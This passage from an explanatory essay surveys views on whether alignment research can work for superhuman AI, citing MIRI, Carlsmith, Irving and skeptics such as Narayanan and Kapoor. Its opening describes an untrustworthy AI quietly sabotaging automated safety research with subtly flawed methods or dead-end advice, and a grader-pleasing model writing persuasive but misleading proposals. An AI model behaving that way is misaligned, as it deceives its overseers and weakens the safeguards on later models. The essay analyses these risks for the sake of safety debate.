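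Automated research would also give an untrustworthy AI a way to weaken its successors' safeguards without doing anything that looks dangerous. It could propose a method with a subtle flaw or recommend a dead end. Companies can reduce the risk by having different models check each other's work and by repeating important experiments, but both are easier for numerical results than for advice about what to study next.

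Even an honest AI researcher could mislead people by accident. A model that has learned to please its grader may write proposals that look convincing to the people who judge them. If those people then use its work to train the next model, their errors of judgment become part of the method for overseeing it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving says people can usually judge and correct a model's work up to some threshold, after which models increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors.

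### Whether the field is ready

MIRI believes the field is nowhere near ready. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, compare it to alchemy, because researchers have techniques and hopes but no mature theory of the systems they are trying to control. They argue that engineers usually learn from failures, but that the first failure with a superhuman AI could leave nobody able to try again. They also reject the plan to have AI solve the problem, arguing that an AI capable enough to solve it would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people would not know which of its proposed solutions to believe.

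Someone who holds this view would want a theory that explains, before anyone switches on a much more capable system, why that system's aims will remain what people intended. The theory would also have to correctly predict surprising things about existing models. Better scores on current tests would do little to reassure them. Since MIRI doesn't expect such a theory in time, it would regard an enforceable international halt as more important progress than any single technical result.

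Critics of MIRI's position can point out that people have often controlled things before they had a full theory of them. Engineers built useful steam engines before anyone worked out thermodynamics. MIRI can reply that a boiler explosion killed only the people nearby, so everyone else could learn from it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will get useful warnings before AI fails in a way they cannot reverse.

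Carlsmith and many researchers at AI companies think this research will work for minds smarter than humans, or at least could if developers are careful. In their view, developers need a method that makes each system safe enough to help with the next one, not a method that works for every possible mind. By that standard, the fall in unethical choices after Anthropic taught Claude reasons for acting ethically is progress, as are AI systems that do research and reduce known failures, provided that each improvement carries over to the next model.

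Researchers can test the step-by-step view by using weaker models to forecast how training will affect stronger ones, as *Alignment Forecasting* did. Repeated success would support taking another step, while frequent surprises or safety gains that disappear after long reinforcement learning would count against it. A continuing decline in how well people can monitor models would also count against it, because the plan depends on noticing mistakes early. Companies would also have to be willing to wait when the evidence is poor, and the history of the Superalignment team gives some reason to doubt that they will.

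Irving's position lies between these two. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years and that the companies' alignment plans might work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He would count either a more rigorous method or a clear account of why alignment is difficult as progress. Finding such obstacles is one of Resolution's stated aims. A proof that a popular approach must fail under realistic conditions would be useful because it could stop companies from relying on that approach.

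Other researchers doubt that anyone can usefully study superhuman AI before it exists. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and to remain subject to ordinary controls such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. A person with this view would measure progress by whether deployed systems fail less often and whether hospitals, banks and governments cope better with the failures that remain.

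The skeptics are right that assumptions about a machine nobody has built are hard to test, and that a theory can become more elaborate without becoming more accurate. The work they prefer, such as better access controls, would help now against both careless and scheming agents, and it does not depend on settling how intelligent AI will become.

Researchers can study a capability gap before a superhuman system exists, as the weak-to-strong experiments show. Skeptics can accept these experiments and still deny that they show what a broadly superhuman AI would do. Experiments with a small, known gap may leave out the behavior that would make a large gap dangerous.
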